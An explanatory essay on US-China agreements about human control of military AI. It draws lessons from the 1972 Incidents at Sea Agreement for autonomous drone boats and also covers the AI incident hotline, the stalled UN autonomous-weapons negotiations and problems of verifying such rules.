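After Presidents Trump and Xi held talks in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed on a broader principle, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to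 keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Much depends on how "major" and "involved" are interpreted. A drone boat that sinks a coastguard cutter on a routine patrol is not carrying out a major operation. A general who approves a campaign is involved in it, even if software then picks every target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations unless states clearly define which decisions people must make.

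### How the Incidents at Sea Agreement worked

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely and sometimes aimed their guns at each other. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972.

The agreement required ships to keep far enough apart to avoid a collision, and it banned mock attacks, such as pointing guns or missile launchers at a passing ship. Crews had to use agreed flags, lights and sounds to show what they were about to do. Each navy normally had to give three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. The agreement did not limit how many ships or weapons either navy had. After an incident, the navies exchanged information through their attachés in Washington and Moscow, and their officers met every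 year to review how the agreement was working.

These rules made behaviour easier to interpret. A captain who saw a gun pointing at his ship knew that the other crew was breaking a rule. If the other crew kept its guns level and signalled a turn, he had less reason to fear an attack. The yearly meetings also let officers settle complaints without a public quarrel between governments.

The agreement has a good record. John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were much rarer than in the 1960s and early 1970s, though other changes in relations between the two countries may explain part of the fall. The agreement also did not prevent deliberate confrontation. In February 1988, Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in a part of the Black Sea that the Soviet Union claimed as its own.

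Later agreements have had mixed results. CNAS notes that the United States and China signed agreements in 1998 and 2014 on encounters at sea and in the air, but that incidents continued. India and China fought on their border in 2020 despite agreements to prevent it, but both sides mostly kept their promise not to use firearms, which probably saved lives.

### Who answers the radio on an uncrewed ship?

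CNAS proposes an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modeled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would agree how their autonomous boats and aircraft should behave near other forces, share information about sending them into disputed areas, and possibly set up a hotline for incidents.

The 1972 agreement relied on captains who could see the other ship, reply to it and use their judgement. If an uncrewed boat has a working link to its base, a remote operator can answer the radio but may have a poor view of the scene. If the link fails, software on the boat has to reply. A language model could probably hold the conversation, but if it said the boat would turn away, the other captain would not know whether that message had any effect on the software steering the boat.

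A simpler rule would require any boat that loses contact to hold its fire, turn away and broadcast an agreed signal. A rival could then drive the boats off by jamming them. A navy might accept that risk in peacetime, when the alternative is a boat that nobody can recall, but it would probably drop the rule in a war.

The ban on aiming weapons is also hard to apply to a small boat packed with explosives, because the boat is itself the weapon and steering it towards a ship amounts to aiming it. At 40 knots, the boat covers a kilometre in about 49 seconds. To give a captain five minutes to decide how to respond, it would have to stay more than 6 kilometres away, which may be impossible in a narrow strait.

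Radio contact between ships does not always resolve an incident. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. The drone's operators, on a ship nearby, radioed to ask for it back, but the Chinese ship left with it. China returned the drone a few days later. The crew might have been more hesitant to seize a boat with sailors on board.

CNAS considers two additions to the agreement. States could mark their drones with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are. But an operator can change a drone's settings without changing its paint, and a rival who misunderstood the marking could be worse off than if there were no marking. States could also keep autonomous systems out of certain areas. But the most dangerous areas are usually ones that two states claim, and a state that kept its drones out might seem to be giving up its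 claim.

### The US-China incident channel

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They are nearly identical, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", and neither quoted passage defines an incident.

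In November, Bessent said the channel would let either country promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving AI. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from a Russian state outlet, also quotes him as saying the two sides expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. The channel therefore seems intended more for commercial AI than for military systems such as drone boats.

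According to China's account of the September summit, reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating during them. This second plan may matter more at sea, since an autonomous incidents agreement would fit naturally into it, but the Chinese statement gave few details.

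A channel is useful only if a government knows what has gone wrong. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. China has more power over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies. These gaps matter less for drones, because an armed force should find out when one of its own drones opens fire. They matter more when the fault is in a commercial model the armed force has bought.

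A hotline also works at human speed. If two groups of drones fight for 90 seconds, the call will come too late to stop them, but it could still prevent the governments from sending in larger forces.

### The United Nations talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. In October 2026, 163 states supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations on a legally binding instrument. The convention's review conference in Geneva the following month did not agree to start those negotiations.

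Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal treaty negotiations, and about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article, mainly blames Russian objections during an all-night session. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal.

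The conference instead gave government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are reasonable, because states have agreed to draft an instrument for the first time, but any state can still block it in 2028.

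A treaty might also do less to prevent unwanted war than its supporters hope. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those that directly target people. The first ban would reduce the risk of accidental escalation if states could agree on how to measure predictability. The second could save many lives, but it would not cover an autonomous boat designed to attack other vessels, the kind of weapon most likely to start a fight between two navies.

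### Cheating, excuses and the cost of restraint

Limits on a drone's software are hard to verify, partly because its owner could change the software after inspectors left. CNAS replies that other states can observe how a drone behaves without seeing its code. A ship's radar can measure whether a drone boat stayed 6 kilometres away, so a rule about distance is much easier to check than a rule that a human must approve every shot. But good behaviour in peacetime reveals little about what the boat would do in a war.

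A government could also order an attack and blame the machine. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an attack was a malfunction. If the attacker would claim a malfunction either way, the claim gives the victim no reason to change that estimate. But suppose the attacker also opens the boat's records and withdraws every boat of that type for a month. If a government would always do this after a real malfunction, but only one time in ten after ordering an attack, the estimate rises to 81 per cent.

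The boat's records could include its sensor data, its software version and every command it received. To show that nobody altered the records later, a navy could regularly send a neutral country a digital fingerprint of them, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them. The fingerprint would not reveal their contents, but it could not prove that they were accurate to begin with, or that no commander had given a secret order before the boat left port.

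Opening the records would also expose how the boat's sensors work and how to deceive them. Many governments would refuse, and the Pentagon has withheld even its own report on the Minab strike. A state may therefore be unable to prove that a malfunction was real without revealing secrets it wants to keep. Withdrawing the boats and paying compensation would reveal less, and would still be burdensome enough to make malfunction an unattractive excuse.

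Restraint can also disadvantage the side that shows it. At the A Coruña summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to bind themselves more tightly than their adversaries. CNAS gives the example of submarine warfare. Before the First World War, the rules for attacking merchant ships required warships to provide for the safety of the crews. Submarines could do this only by surfacing, which left them open to attack, and during the war they began sinking ships without warning.

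Some rules avoid this dilemma. CNAS compares them to driving on the right-hand side of the road, which drivers do because they do not want to crash. It suggests that states could announce that their autonomous vessels will never fire first but will fire back. If two navies have 20 boats each and a surprise attack would sink four, the side that waits still has 16 and loses little by following the rule. If the attack would sink 16, navies would probably abandon the rule in a serious crisis. A navy could make the rule safer to follow by spreading out its boats, much as secure second-strike forces make it safer for a nuclear state to wait.

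Longer testing is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, because a state that delays a useful weapon goes without it in the meantime. Trump's position in September 2026 reflects this difference. He agreed to the incident channel, which would not delay any American system, but told reporters after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".
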